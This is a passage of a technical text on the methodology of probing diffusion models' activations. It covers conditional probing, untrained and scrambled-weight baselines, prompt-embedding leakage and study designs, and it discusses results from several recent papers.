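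The gain of 15 points would show that a linear probe can predict the dog's side more accurately from these activations than from the inputs alone. With a deterministic sampler, the inputs completely determine the side, so the gain would not mean that they lacked this information. The gain also would not show that training was responsible, which requires comparison with an untrained baseline, or that later layers use the information, which requires interventions.

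A gain of zero would also be ambiguous after the first step, because the denoiser's earlier passes have already shaped the noisy latent. Conditional probing at one step measures only what the network contributes in that pass.

### Interactions between the prompt and the latent

The probe in the table has a further weakness, which is that it can only add up evidence from its inputs. For two classes, its score is

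w_c · c + w_x · x_t + b

The first term depends only on the prompt and the second only on the latent, so the prompt cannot change how the probe weights any feature of the latent.

Suppose every prompt is either "a black dog and a white cat" or "a white dog and a black cat", and the task is to predict which side of the image the dog is on. The noisy latent shows which side has the darker animal, but not which animal it is. The dog is on the darker side with the first prompt and on the lighter side with the second, so the prompt and the latent together determine the dog's side. If all four combinations of prompt and darker side are equally common, the prompt alone and the latent alone each give 50% accuracy.

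Joining them doesn't help a linear probe. Switching the prompt should reverse the answer, but in the formula above it moves the score by the same amount whichever side is darker. The best linear rule gets three of the four combinations right, and a probe trained to minimise log loss does worse, because it minimises that loss by giving each side a probability of 50%. If one number in the activations encoded the correct combination, accuracy would rise to 100%. Conditional probing would measure a gain of 50 points for a calculation that a very small neural network could do.

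Hewitt and colleagues also used linear probes, so their method doesn't avoid this problem by itself. A researcher can add a stronger baseline, such as a small neural network trained on the joined inputs or a linear probe given products of prompt and latent features. If the activations still improve accuracy, simple interactions of this kind can't fully explain the gain. No baseline is a natural stopping point, because one strong enough to reproduce the denoiser's own calculations could match any probe on the activations, by the data-processing inequality. Researchers therefore always have to report the kind of probe along with the gain.

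### Reading a latent that looks like noise

It is hard to guess intuitively how well a probe on the noisy latent will do. Suppose two classes of image have latents with 16,384 independent entries, each with a variance of 1, and every entry has a mean of +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other. Each latent is then scaled by 0.2, and enough noise is added to keep the variance of each entry at about 1. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, this corresponds to around timestep 790 of 1,000. The class now shifts each entry by only 0.01 in either direction, and noise makes up 96% of the variance.

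The ideal linear probe adds up all the entries and checks whether the total is positive. The class moves the total by 16,384 × 0.01, or about 164, while the random variation in the total has a standard deviation of √16,384 = 128. The accuracy is therefore

Φ(0.2 × 0.05 × 128) = Φ(1.28) ≈ 90%

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. If the two class averages were only 0.05 apart, at +0.025 and −0.025, the accuracy would be 74%.

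| Part of the latent that the probe receives | Ideal accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 entry | 50.4% |
| 1 position (4 entries) | 50.8% |
| 8 × 8 positions (256 entries) | 56.4% |
| The whole latent (16,384 entries) | 90.0% |

A linear probe on this whole latent is 90% accurate, but a per-position probe would be almost useless.

The entries of real latents are not independent. Shifting every entry in the same direction resembles a change in overall brightness or colour, and images within a class also differ in these. Suppose the average entry varies between images of the same class with a standard deviation of 0.3. After mixing, this standard deviation is 0.06, six times the shift caused by the class, and the accuracy of the same probe falls to about 57%. Two classes are easiest to tell apart when they differ in a broad pattern that varies little within each class.

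Some properties survive extreme noise. In the noisiest latents used to train Stable Diffusion, the picture is multiplied by 0.068, but the noise in the average of one channel has a standard deviation of only 0.016, because the average covers 4,096 positions. If some pictures had a channel average of +0.5 and others −0.5, these averages would shrink to ±0.034, which is still enough to tell the pictures apart about 99% of the time. Lin and colleagues found that the model had learned to rely on these averages. Generation starts from pure noise, whose averages are close to 0, so the model produced pictures of medium brightness even for the prompt "solid black background". After they changed the schedule so that the last level was pure noise and trained the model further, it could produce very dark and very bright pictures.

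Coarse content survives best, and *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* expresses this as a signal-to-noise ratio for each spatial frequency (u, v), a pattern of light and dark with a given width and direction:

SNR(u, v) = ā_T / (1 − ā_T) · E[(X_0^{u,v})²]

where X_0^{u,v} is the strength of that pattern in the clean latent. The same work uses this to choose the average colour of generated images, by adding a faint trace of that colour to the initial noise.

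Noise that destroys fine detail may preserve much of the information about labels such as object type. In *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, Premkumar (2026) estimated the mutual information between images and their class labels from the difference between a denoiser's outputs with and without the label. In models that work directly on pixels, this information came mainly from what the image depicts, while most of the information stored in the network was used to reconstruct small-scale detail.

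### The effect of a small training set

The 90% accuracy in the example assumes that the probe already knows how the classes differ. A real probe has to learn 16,384 weights from its training images, and errors in those weights add up. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, analysed a simple linear classifier that averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new example to the nearer average. With N examples per class and d numbers in each, its accuracy is approximately

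Φ( m / √[1 + (1 + d / 2m²) / N + d / (4m²N²)] )

where m is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either class average, in standard deviations of the noise. In the example above, m is 1.28 and d is 16,384. Suppose a network also summarised the latent in 640 numbers, without losing any of the difference between the classes. The formula gives these accuracies:

| Training images per class | Probe on all 16,384 numbers | Probe on 640 numbers |
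|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 90% |

The summary contains no more information than the latent, and with unlimited data a linear probe would do no better on the summary. With 100 images per class, the probe still scores 20 points higher on the summary, purely because it has fewer weights to learn. With 246 training images, as many as Chen and colleagues had, split evenly between the two classes in the example, a probe on the flattened latent would have reached only about 58% accuracy, making the latent appear to contain almost no information about the class.

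Turgeman and Tirer prove that a suitable summary improves this classifier for any finite number of examples when the classes are equally common in the training set. They also show that one can learn such a summary from unlabelled data, so a network trained without the labels could provide it. They found a similar effect in small photographs with added noise. A deep classifier made fewer errors when trained on the output of a separate denoising network than when trained on the noisy images, and the relative benefit first grew and then shrank as they added training images.

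The usable information of Xu and colleagues assumes the best predictor in V, so it leaves this effect out, but a measured probe score includes it. A gain in conditional probing can therefore mean that the activations are more readable or only that the probe learns from them faster. Repeating both probes with increasing numbers of images is one way to tell these apart. In the example, the advantage of the 640 numbers would fall from 20 points to 5 by 10,000 images per class. If an advantage levels off well above zero instead, faster learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Averaging the latent over blocks before probing also helps, because it keeps most of the latent's broad patterns while giving the baseline fewer weights to learn.

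## Comparisons with untrained networks

An untrained baseline tests whether training made a property easier to read. A probe nearly failed on the randomised Stable Diffusion network of Chen and colleagues, but probes on other untrained networks have scored much higher, occasionally as high as on trained ones.

### Why a probe can succeed on random weights

A network with random weights preserves much of its input. Multiplying a vector by a random matrix scrambles it, but if the output has at least as many numbers as the input, a linear probe can almost always undo the scrambling. In a transformer, each block also adds its output to its input, so the embedded image remains part of the sum after many blocks.

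Many transformers also add a position code to each image patch. The classifier that Sanghavi studied divides an image into 196 patches and represents each by 768 numbers. Even if the 196 codes are random vectors, they are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear function of the code can assign a separate depth to each patch position.

Finally, random layers create new features. Each unit computes some arbitrary nonlinear function of the input, and a linear probe can combine many of these into an approximation of something that is not linear in the input. Suppose a property g(x) is a weighted average over all possible random features ψ_ω(x), with weights β(ω):

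g(x) = E_ω[β(ω) · ψ_ω(x)]

A layer of d independent random units contains a sample of d such features. A linear probe can compute the sample average:

ĝ(x) = (1/d) · Σ β(ω_i) · ψ_{ω_i}(x)

The error shrinks as the sample of features grows. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where d is the number of features, K is the largest size a feature can have and R² is the average of β(ω)². With enough features, a linear probe can therefore read almost any sufficiently smooth property from an untrained network.

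The number of random features needed may be far larger than the width of any layer, because R is large when the property is a complicated function of the input. The result also shows only that good probe weights exist, not that training on a few hundred images would find them. Random features contain no information that the input lacks, so a probe on random features of a noisy latent can at most approximate the best guess about the picture that the latent allows.

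Sanghavi's experiments illustrate how much random layers can contribute. In one task, linear probes ranked patches by how likely they were to contain an object boundary, and the rankings were scored by average precision. About 34% of the test patches contained a boundary, so a random ranking would score about 0.34. In the trained network, the probe reached 0.833 at the fifth layer. In a network with random weights, it scored 0.39 before the first block and about 0.60 from the third block onwards. The random blocks made boundaries easier to detect with a linear probe, presumably because a boundary is a contrast in either direction, which random nonlinear features capture better than a linear function of the pixels does.

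The other task was the depth prediction described earlier. With depths divided by 10 metres, the lowest mean error was 0.0875 with trained weights and about 0.107 with random ones. Sanghavi attributes the random network's score to position but did not test this. Position is probably not the whole explanation, because the linear probe's error fell from 0.120 before the first block, where the random network's activations should already include position codes, to 0.111 after four random blocks. A probe with a hidden layer reached 0.112 before the first block, so the random blocks reduced the linear probe's error about as much as adding a hidden layer would have.

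On the trained network, the larger probe did slightly worse than the linear probe on both tasks, even though it had about 197,000 weights instead of 769. Its best depth error was 0.092 and its best boundary score was 0.826. Sanghavi concludes that the trained network represents both properties linearly. The larger probe may also have overfitted, since the depth task had only 675 training photographs.

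### Pretrained and random image encoders

Kutluozen and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation. They drew pairs of numbers between −1 and 1, converted each pair into 256 random cosine features, and passed these through a small neural network. They then used a linear probe to recover the original pair. When the network's weights were random, the probe's R² rose steadily with the network's width and was close to 1 at a width of about 100. Beyond that width, R² was nearly the same for the random network as for one trained to output the two numbers.

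Two noiseless numbers are much simpler than a picture, so a further experiment used DINOv3, an image encoder trained on photographs without labels. The dataset had 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two visual styles, and every scene contained four people and two animals. Ridge regression predicted the 12 coordinates of these figures from the encoder's vector of 768 numbers. The mean R² was 0.88 for the pretrained encoder and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. The difference was largest for the animals, which were small, with an R² of 0.87 for the pretrained encoder and 0.17 for the random one.

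Much of this gap came from the probe's penalty on large weights. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus α times the sum of the squared weights. The random encoders' activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than those of the pretrained ones. To make equally large predictions from activations with 20 times less variance, a probe needs weights √20 times as large, which multiplies the penalty by 20. The first comparison used α = 1 for both encoders. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose α separately for each by cross-validation, the random encoder's R² doubled to 0.66 while the pretrained encoder's rose only to 0.91, which shrank the gap from 0.55 to 0.25.

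With tuned penalties, the random encoder also did better in larger versions of DINOv3. Its R² was 0.45 with 384 numbers, 0.66 with 768 and 0.74 with 1,024, while the pretrained encoder scored 0.86, 0.91 and 0.91. Random-feature theory would predict the random encoder's improvement with width, but the versions also differ in other ways.

A linear probe on the scenes themselves, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than a probe on either encoder's output, although the pixel probe had four times as many inputs. Training improved on random weights mainly by making the encoder lose less of the position information that was already readable from the pixels. Someone who compared the pretrained encoder only with the random one could easily have concluded that the pretrained encoder had computed the positions.

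The gap between trained and untrained networks also depends on the property being probed. In an earlier set of drawings, each of a single face, probes on the random encoder predicted the face's position, size and skin colour as well as probes on the pretrained one. For the shape of the eyes and mouth and the colour of the eyes, probes reached an R² of at most 0.23 on the random encoder and between 0.67 and 0.99 on the pretrained one. If denoisers behave similarly, an untrained baseline will be hardest to beat for large objects and overall colour.

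### Reverse predictivity, spectral concentration and transfer

Kutluozen and colleagues argue that even a large advantage over random weights does not show whether a property is one of the main things that vary in the activations or a faint signal that a probe can extract. They propose three measures to tell these cases apart.

Reverse predictivity runs the regression backwards. It predicts the activations h from the properties z, and measures how much of the activations' total variance the prediction explains:

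R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constant. Suppose 12 of a layer's 768 numbers are exactly the 12 coordinates, the other 756 are unrelated to them, and all have the same variance. An ordinary probe would have an R² of 1, but reverse predictivity would be 12/768, or about 0.016. DINOv3's reverse predictivity was 0.18 with pretrained weights and 0.02 with random ones. Twelve coordinates can account for variation in at most 12 directions, so reverse predictivity can't exceed the share of variance in the 12 directions where the activations vary most. In one of the two styles, the pretrained encoder reached 35% of this ceiling and the random one reached 5%.

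Spectral concentration measures how well the properties linearly predict these main directions. It takes as many main directions as there are independent properties, rescales each to the same variance, and computes the average share of that variance explained by a linear function of the properties. It is 1 if linear functions of the properties completely determine the main directions, however much variance the directions had before rescaling.

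To measure transfer across styles, Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on scenes in one style, with dolphins and turtles, and tested it on scenes with the same layout in a second style, with horses. For DINOv3's averaged patch activations, the correlation between predicted and true position fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For random weights, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The gap between pretrained and random weights was as large across styles as within one, which they regard as their strongest evidence that pretraining adds structure beyond random features.

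The table gives results with tuned penalties, averaged over the two styles. CLIP is an encoder trained to match images with captions.

| Encoder (pretrained / random) | Ordinary R² | Reverse predictivity | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
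| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

ResNet-50 is the only convolutional network in the table. With random weights, it did slightly better than the pretrained version on the ordinary probe and much better across styles. This is a reason for caution when studying a U-Net, which is also convolutional. Kutluozen and colleagues report ResNet-50 separately because its normalisation layers used untrained statistics.

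Networks with random weights can also score higher on these measures than trained ones. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of images of one simple object in a plain room, DINOv3 with random weights had a reverse predictivity of 0.67, compared with 0.11 for the pretrained encoder, although both had an ordinary R² of 0.96. The object and its surroundings account for most of the variation in the pixels, so a network scores highly if its representation merely stays close to the input. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat high scores as necessary but not sufficient for what they call a linear world model, in which the chosen properties account for most of the variance.

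They also state that a low score rules out this arrangement only for the properties tested, and that the measures underrate properties the network represents along low-variance directions or a curved surface. A comparison between networks can also depend on how one encodes the properties as numbers. In two of six comparisons on standard test sets, a different encoding changed which network had the higher reverse predictivity.

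All of these networks are image encoders given clean images, not diffusion models. A denoiser's activations also vary with the added noise, which by itself would lower reverse predictivity. A denoiser could represent depth along a few low-variance directions, use it at every step and still score close to 0. An ordinary probe with a well-tuned random baseline is a more direct test of whether training made a property readable.

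### Untrained diffusion models

*RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) includes an untrained baseline for Wan 2.2, a large open video generator with a diffusion transformer. Jain and Wu simulated 5,000 short videos of objects falling, rolling and colliding, added noise to the videos' latents at five levels, and passed the noisy latents through the network once. At each of the 30 blocks, they averaged the activations over the patches that covered an object and trained a probe to predict the object's position in three dimensions. For the baseline, they repeated this with the transformer's weights reset and the trained autoencoder kept.

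| Weights | Position, linear probe (R²) | Position, probe with a hidden layer (R²) | Contact, linear probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.388 | 0.769 | 0.696 |
| Pretrained | 0.709 | 0.878 | 0.799 |
| Fine-tuned on the simulated videos | 0.785 | 0.924 | 0.837 |

The scores are averages over all blocks and noise levels. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to an object that is touching something than to one that isn't, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

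Jain and Wu conclude that the effect of training is clearest with a linear probe, because a more powerful one can recover position from the random network too. The difference in R² between the pretrained and random networks is 0.32 with the linear probe and 0.11 with the more powerful one. But pretraining cut the unexplained variance roughly in half with both probes, from 0.61 to 0.29 with the linear probe and from 0.23 to 0.12 with the more powerful one. By that measure, the effect of training is almost as clear with the more powerful probe.

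Two features of this experiment made the task easier for the random network. The simulator's masks selected the patches to average, so the task didn't require finding the object, and the first frame's latent stayed free of noise. But in the study by Chen and colleagues, the probe itself had to distinguish the object from its background, which is one reason the scores of the two random denoisers are hard to compare. In Wan, the gap in position scores nearly closed at the last of the five points on the noise schedule. That would make sense if this point was the least noisy, where the latent itself shows the object clearly.

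Jain and Wu also tested whether the pretrained denoiser uses the position information. When they removed the directions from which a linear probe could read position, about 34 of 3,072 on average, the denoising loss rose by 0.602. It rose by 0.012 when they removed the same number of random directions, and by 0.023 when they removed the same amount of variance along the main directions of variation.

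*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a random baseline that is much harder to interpret. The study probed two networks that simulate Atari games, one of them a diffusion U-Net called DIAMOND. For the horizontal position of the ball in Breakout, the best layer of the trained DIAMOND had an R² of 0.81, while the random model scored −1.21. A negative R² means the probe did worse than always predicting the average. The random model also scored −1.14 for the position of the player's paddle, which a linear probe on the raw pixels predicted almost perfectly.

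A ridge probe with a large enough penalty shrinks its weights towards zero and scores about 0 even on useless features, so a score of −1.2 indicates a badly fitted probe. Zhang used the same penalty throughout. Some early layers of the trained DIAMOND scored worse than the random model for ball position, as low as −1.45. Zhang also doesn't say which of the two simulators the random model was based on, so the baseline is little help in judging what training added to DIAMOND.

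### Fresh and scrambled weights

Researchers can reset a denoiser by reinitialising its weights or by scrambling the trained ones. Scrambling means shuffling the values within each weight matrix or redrawing them with the same mean and variance. Training often changes the scale of the weights considerably, so a freshly initialised network differs from the trained one in scale as well as in what it has learned. Scrambling preserves the scale of the weights while destroying their learned arrangement.

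*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares trained language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with two kinds of untrained network: models with redrawn weights and models with the actual weights from the start of training. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and uses another language model to score how well a short explanation predicts where each feature is active. In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores. On several measures, the networks with redrawn weights were closer to the trained network than those with the actual starting weights were. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights explains this.

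In deeper layers, the trained networks' features responded to a wider range of words, while the random networks' features remained tied to one or a few. A single average score did not show this difference.

For a diffusion transformer, the choice between fresh and scrambled weights can decide what the baseline measures. The original design, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes, cuts the noisy latent into patches, embeds them as vectors and processes them in a stack of blocks. Information about the noise level and the class label enters each block through a scheme called adaLN-Zero. In simplified form, each attention or feedforward layer F computes

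h_new = h + a · F((1 + g) · LN(h) + b)

where LN is a normalisation, and a small network computes the vectors a, b and g from the noise level and the label. The "Zero" refers to the start of training, when the last layer of that small network has only zeros as weights. Then a is 0, the second term vanishes, and h_new = h. Every block starts as the identity.

In a freshly initialised model of this kind, the activations after the last block are the same as those before the first. They contain the embedded patch and its position code, but nothing about the label, the noise level or the neighbouring patches. They also lack the random features that helped the linear probe in Sanghavi's classifier. Probing the untrained model therefore gives only an input baseline, which is weak if the probe reads one position at a time.

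With patches of 2 × 2 positions and four channels, such a probe has access to only 16 of the latent's numbers. In the earlier example of two classes whose latents differ slightly in every entry, it would be right 51.6% of the time, compared with 90% for an ideal probe on the whole latent. A trained denoiser could beat this baseline just by averaging neighbouring patches. A probe that first averages the activations over all patches would reach 90% on the untrained network, so the size of the apparent training effect would depend heavily on the probe's design.

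Scrambling the trained weights, including those of the small network that computes a, b and g, avoids this problem because the blocks then change their input. Designs differ in which layers start at zero, so studies that use newly initialized weights should report how they initialized them. Jain and Wu don't report this, so it is unclear how much the random blocks in their baseline changed their input. A simple check is to measure whether the activations change from block to block.

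### A fair comparison

Researchers usually want to know what the denoiser contributes, so they should randomise only the denoiser. A random autoencoder would produce latents that the trained denoiser never receives. For a text-to-image model, keeping the trained text encoder is equally important, but it makes the baseline stronger because random cross-attention can pass on parts of the prompt embedding. A probe might then detect "dog" in the activations of an untrained denoiser. Heap and colleagues similarly randomised their language models both with and without keeping the trained word embeddings.

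The trained and random networks should also receive the same noisy latents. This is easy with real photographs, since one can add noise to a photograph's latent and pass the result through each network once. For generated images, one has to record the latents from the trained model's run and feed them to the random network step by step. It is unclear whether Chen and colleagues did this.

One random network may be unusually good or bad, so a baseline should use several. Kutluozen and colleagues used five random networks for the base version of DINOv3. Across these networks and resampled test scenes, the 95% interval for the gap in reverse predictivity in one style was 0.182 to 0.191. The choice of random weights therefore made little difference for such a wide network. Sanghavi used one random network, and Jain and Wu don't say how many they used.

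The probe needs separate tuning for each network. One can choose the penalty by cross-validation within the training images, as Kutluozen and colleagues did, over a range wide enough for activations of very different sizes. For probes trained by gradient descent, the learning rate and length of training also need tuning for each network. Jain and Wu used the same settings for every probe. Their linear probes for object velocity in the pretrained network had an average R² of −15, so at least some of the fits were poor. Unsuitable settings may also have lowered the random network's position score. They could have contributed to the poor result for the randomised Stable Diffusion network as well.

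Averages over layers can hide where training matters. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) measured a signal of memorised text in a small language model. Averaged over layers, the effect was 0.188 in a random network and 0.323 in the trained one. In the random network, it was largest after the first layer, at 0.327, and had vanished by the sixth. In the trained network, it peaked at 0.643 after the fourth layer and was still 0.241 after the sixth. In Sanghavi's boundary scores, by contrast, the trained classifier's advantage shrank from 0.23 at the fifth layer to 0.02 at the last, where its score had fallen to 0.617. Probing only the last layer would therefore have shown almost no effect of training.

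## Comparisons with the prompt embedding

A probe that beats the untrained baseline may still only be recovering information from the prompt. If a probe on the prompt embedding does as well as the one on the activations, the accuracy is not evidence that the denoiser computed the probed property itself.

### How a probe can read back the prompt

At each image position, cross-attention adds a weighted average of the prompt's value vectors to the activations:

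Σ_j a_j · V_j = (Σ_j a_j · e_j) · W_V

where e_j is the vector for token j, a_j is the attention weight that the position gives to it, and W_V is a fixed matrix. If the prompt is "a black dog", a linear probe can read "dog" from this sum whether or not the position, or even the picture, shows a dog. Newer transformers give the prompt even more ways in. In Qwen-Image, the main model studied in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), text and image tokens share one attention operation in each block.

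In *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor*, Agarwal, Gwilliam and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about photographs from the activations of Stable Diffusion 2.1. When they also gave the denoiser a caption, the language model could learn to extract the caption from the activations.

Yiflach, Atzmon and Chechik (2025), in *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image*, trained a classifier to tell from cross-attention maps whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. A cross-attention map records how strongly each image position attends to one word, and the classifier received only the maps for the two objects. They trained it on maps obtained by inverting labelled images with correct prompts, such as "a dog to the left of a cat". The classifier was very accurate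 in training but failed during generation. When they inverted an image of a dog to the left of a cat using a prompt that said "above", the classifier predicted "above". It had learned to detect traces of the relation word, which were present even in the maps for "dog" and "cat".

### Human ratings of 1,000 nouns

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) compared the denoiser with the prompt embedding directly in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*. They used 1,000 single nouns, such as "bear", as prompts and generated 50 images for each. The labels came from an existing dataset in which people answered 229 questions about every noun, such as "is it dangerous?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Each label is the median of at least three people's answers.

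Braunstein and colleagues trained ridge regressions to predict these ratings from each layer of CLIP's text encoder, which Stable Diffusion uses to encode prompts. At each of the 50 generation steps, they also trained regressions on the output of the U-Net and on its bottleneck, where the grid is smallest. They split the nouns into five groups of 200, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so all 50 images of a noun were on the same side of the split. They used cross-validation within the training groups to choose the penalty on large weights and the number of principal components (the main directions of variation) that the regression receives as input.

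The average error was lowest at the output of CLIP's last layer. It was higher at the bottleneck, where it stayed nearly constant from step to step, and highest at the U-Net's output, where it rose over the early steps and then levelled off. The advantage of CLIP's output was statistically significant at every step. Braunstein and colleagues concluded that CLIP provides the model's human-like knowledge of objects, and that the diffusion process is a "visual decoder" of what CLIP provides.

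The ratings were still decodable at the end of generation. To test each probe, Braunstein and colleagues shuffled the ratings 2,500 times and counted how often the probe's predictions fitted the shuffled ratings better than the real ones. On the final latent, 99.74% of the probes passed at the 5% level, which is all but 3 of the 1,145 probes (229 attributes with five folds each). However, the test is easy to pass. Shuffling doesn't change the mean or variance of the ratings, so the test only checks for a positive correlation between predictions and ratings. With 200 test nouns, a correlation of about 0.12 is enough, which accounts for less than 1.5% of the variation in the ratings.

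RMSE was lower for non-spatial questions, such as "do you love it?", than for spatial ones, such as "does it have corners?", which Braunstein and colleagues found surprising in a model that makes images. But RMSE also depends on how much the ratings vary, and nearly all nouns have the same rating for a non-spatial question such as "is it a person?" Dividing each RMSE by the standard deviation of the ratings would make the two groups easier to compare.

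The study also tested whether the probes separate related attributes. Two attributes count as entangled if their ratings are significantly similar or opposite across nouns, and the study applied the same test to the weights of their probes.

| Probes on | Principal components tried | Pairs entangled only in the ratings | Pairs entangled only in the probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 80–160 | 31.5% | 3.7% |
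| U-Net bottleneck | 600–1,100 | 19.0% | 10.1% |
| U-Net output | 1,550–1,950 | 4.0% | 20.2% |

Braunstein and colleagues took this as further evidence that CLIP represents the attributes most distinctly. But the number of components could produce much of the same pattern. The cosine similarity between two unrelated vectors of k weights varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√k. With 120 components, a similarity must exceed about 0.15 to be significant, but with 1,750 components 0.04 is enough. The test therefore finds entanglement more easily in probes on the U-Net's output.

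### Is the denoiser only a visual decoder?

The ratings are assigned to nouns rather than to individual images. A picture of a white bear and a picture of a brown bear therefore have the same rating for "is it white?", and a probe that correctly identified whether each bear was white would be marked wrong on one of them. Such labels can't be used to test what the denoiser computes about a particular image. Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan a dataset with ratings of the generated images.

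Such labels also favour CLIP in principle. The initial noise is independent of the rating, so everything the noisy latent contains about the rating came from the prompt. The data-processing inequality then becomes

I(Y; h_t) ≤ I(Y; c)

where Y is the rating, h_t the activations and c the prompt embedding. With ideal probes, no layer of the denoiser could have beaten CLIP's output. With linear probes it could have, by making the ratings easier to extract, and it didn't. That is a real finding, although the design made it hard for the denoiser to win.

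CLIP produces one vector per noun, while a denoiser layer produces 50 different ones, all with the same label. For predicting the rating, the differences between seeds are noise, and they are large. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) compared pairs of generated images and found a median squared difference between latents of about 1 when only the seed changed, against about 0.25 when only a style word changed. If one number in the bottleneck equals the rating plus seed noise with half the rating's variance, it can explain at most 1/1.5, or 67%, of the variation in the ratings from a single image, but 99% when averaged over 50 images of the same noun. Braunstein and colleagues treated every image as a separate example. Averaging the activations for each noun first would have allowed a like-for-like comparison with CLIP.

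The probes also differed in size. Each was trained on 800 nouns, so a probe on CLIP had at least five nouns per weight, while a probe on the U-Net's output had about one noun for every two weights. Using 50 images per noun gives 40,000 training examples but only 800 ratings of each attribute. Cross-validation chose the number of components fairly, but the gap between stages might shrink somewhat with more nouns.

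The study shows that people's ratings of nouns are easier to decode from CLIP's output than from any part of the denoiser it tested. One would expect this whether the denoiser only turned CLIP's representation into pixels or also computed the pose, depth and lighting of each object, because none of the 229 ratings depends on those properties.

### How much the text encoder combines

A one-word prompt doesn't require the text encoder to combine anything. With longer prompts, a prompt baseline may predict facts about the whole scene, depending on how much the encoder has already computed. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) investigated this by taking the vectors from an intermediate layer of the text encoder, applying the encoder's final normalisation, and generating images from the result. People and GPT-4V then judged what the images showed. The study used Stable Diffusion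 2.1, whose text encoder is a version of CLIP, and Deep Floyd, whose text encoder is the language model T5.

In Deep Floyd, prompts for a single object began to produce correct images between layers 4 and 16 of the encoder, prompts for a coloured object between layers 16 and 20, and prompts for two coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. Images from early layers often contained the right things in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced clouds as frosting, and only the final layer produced a cake on a cloud.

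The embedding that reaches the denoiser can already specify which colour belongs to which object. If a probe on the denoiser decodes a blue rocket and a green cat, the text encoder may have matched the colours to the objects. The encoder also provides knowledge about single nouns, which fits the results of Braunstein and colleagues. Uncommon animals such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, appeared correctly mainly in images generated from the encoder's upper layers.

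The evidence about the early layers is weaker. The denoiser was trained only on the final layer's vectors, so a wrong image from layer 8 could mean that layer 8 represents the relation in a form the denoiser can't use, though a probe trained on that layer might still find it. But the method shows what the denoiser can use, which a probe doesn't. For prompts with one coloured object or a simple relation, some earlier layer gave a correct image in about 80% of the failures, so the information had been available in a usable form before the final layer.

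### Designs that separate the prompt from the image

How much a prompt can reveal about a label depends on how much the label varies among images with the same prompt. For a numerical label Y,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | c]) + E[Var(Y | c)]

The first term is the variance of the average label across prompts, and the second is the average variance of the labels among images from the same prompt. No probe on the prompt embedding, however powerful, can explain more than the first term. In the study by Braunstein and colleagues, the second term was zero, so in principle the prompt could explain all the variance in the labels.

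Generating several images for each prompt makes it possible to estimate a label's variance between prompts and within prompts without training a probe. Suppose the label is the share of the picture that the main object covers, and 60% of its variance lies between prompts. If a probe on the activations explains 80% of the total variance, the unexplained 20% is at most half of the 40% that lies within prompts. The probe must therefore explain at least half of the variance within prompts, which the prompt embedding can't account for. Chen and colleagues used each caption only once, so their depth data can't be divided this way.

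The simplest design uses one prompt and many seeds. With "a photo of a person", the prompt embedding is identical for every image, so it can't help a probe predict the person's age. Attributes such as gender, age and race suit this design because they can vary under one prompt. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) trained linear classifiers for these three attributes on Stable Diffusion's bottleneck, and their accuracy rose as the image became cleaner. The labels must come from the images rather than the prompt. *Balancing Act* (2024) used an image classifier to label gender and race in photographs of faces, then trained a separate linear classifier for each noise level on the inverted photographs.

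Using many prompts is less safe, even if none of them mentions the attribute. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) collected bottleneck activations for face descriptions that ChatGPT wrote to be gender-neutral, such as "a person with shoulder-length hair in loose waves". The more a prompt's activations resembled those for "a woman" rather than those for "a man", the larger the share of its images that CLIP classified as female. A probe could therefore predict gender from supposedly neutral wording. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the labels and the activations removes these differences, so a study can combine many prompts. However, the initial noise still varies between images and can influence the layout.

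With real photographs, one can leave the prompt empty, as Agarwal and colleagues did before they added captions. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, a language model that used the U-Net's activations scored 37.8%, against 36.6% for one that used CLIP's image encoder. Because the prompt was empty, no text could leak into the activations, so the useful information came from the photograph, although the noisy latent already contained much of it. On a test of open-ended questions, the same approach did much worse than CLIP.

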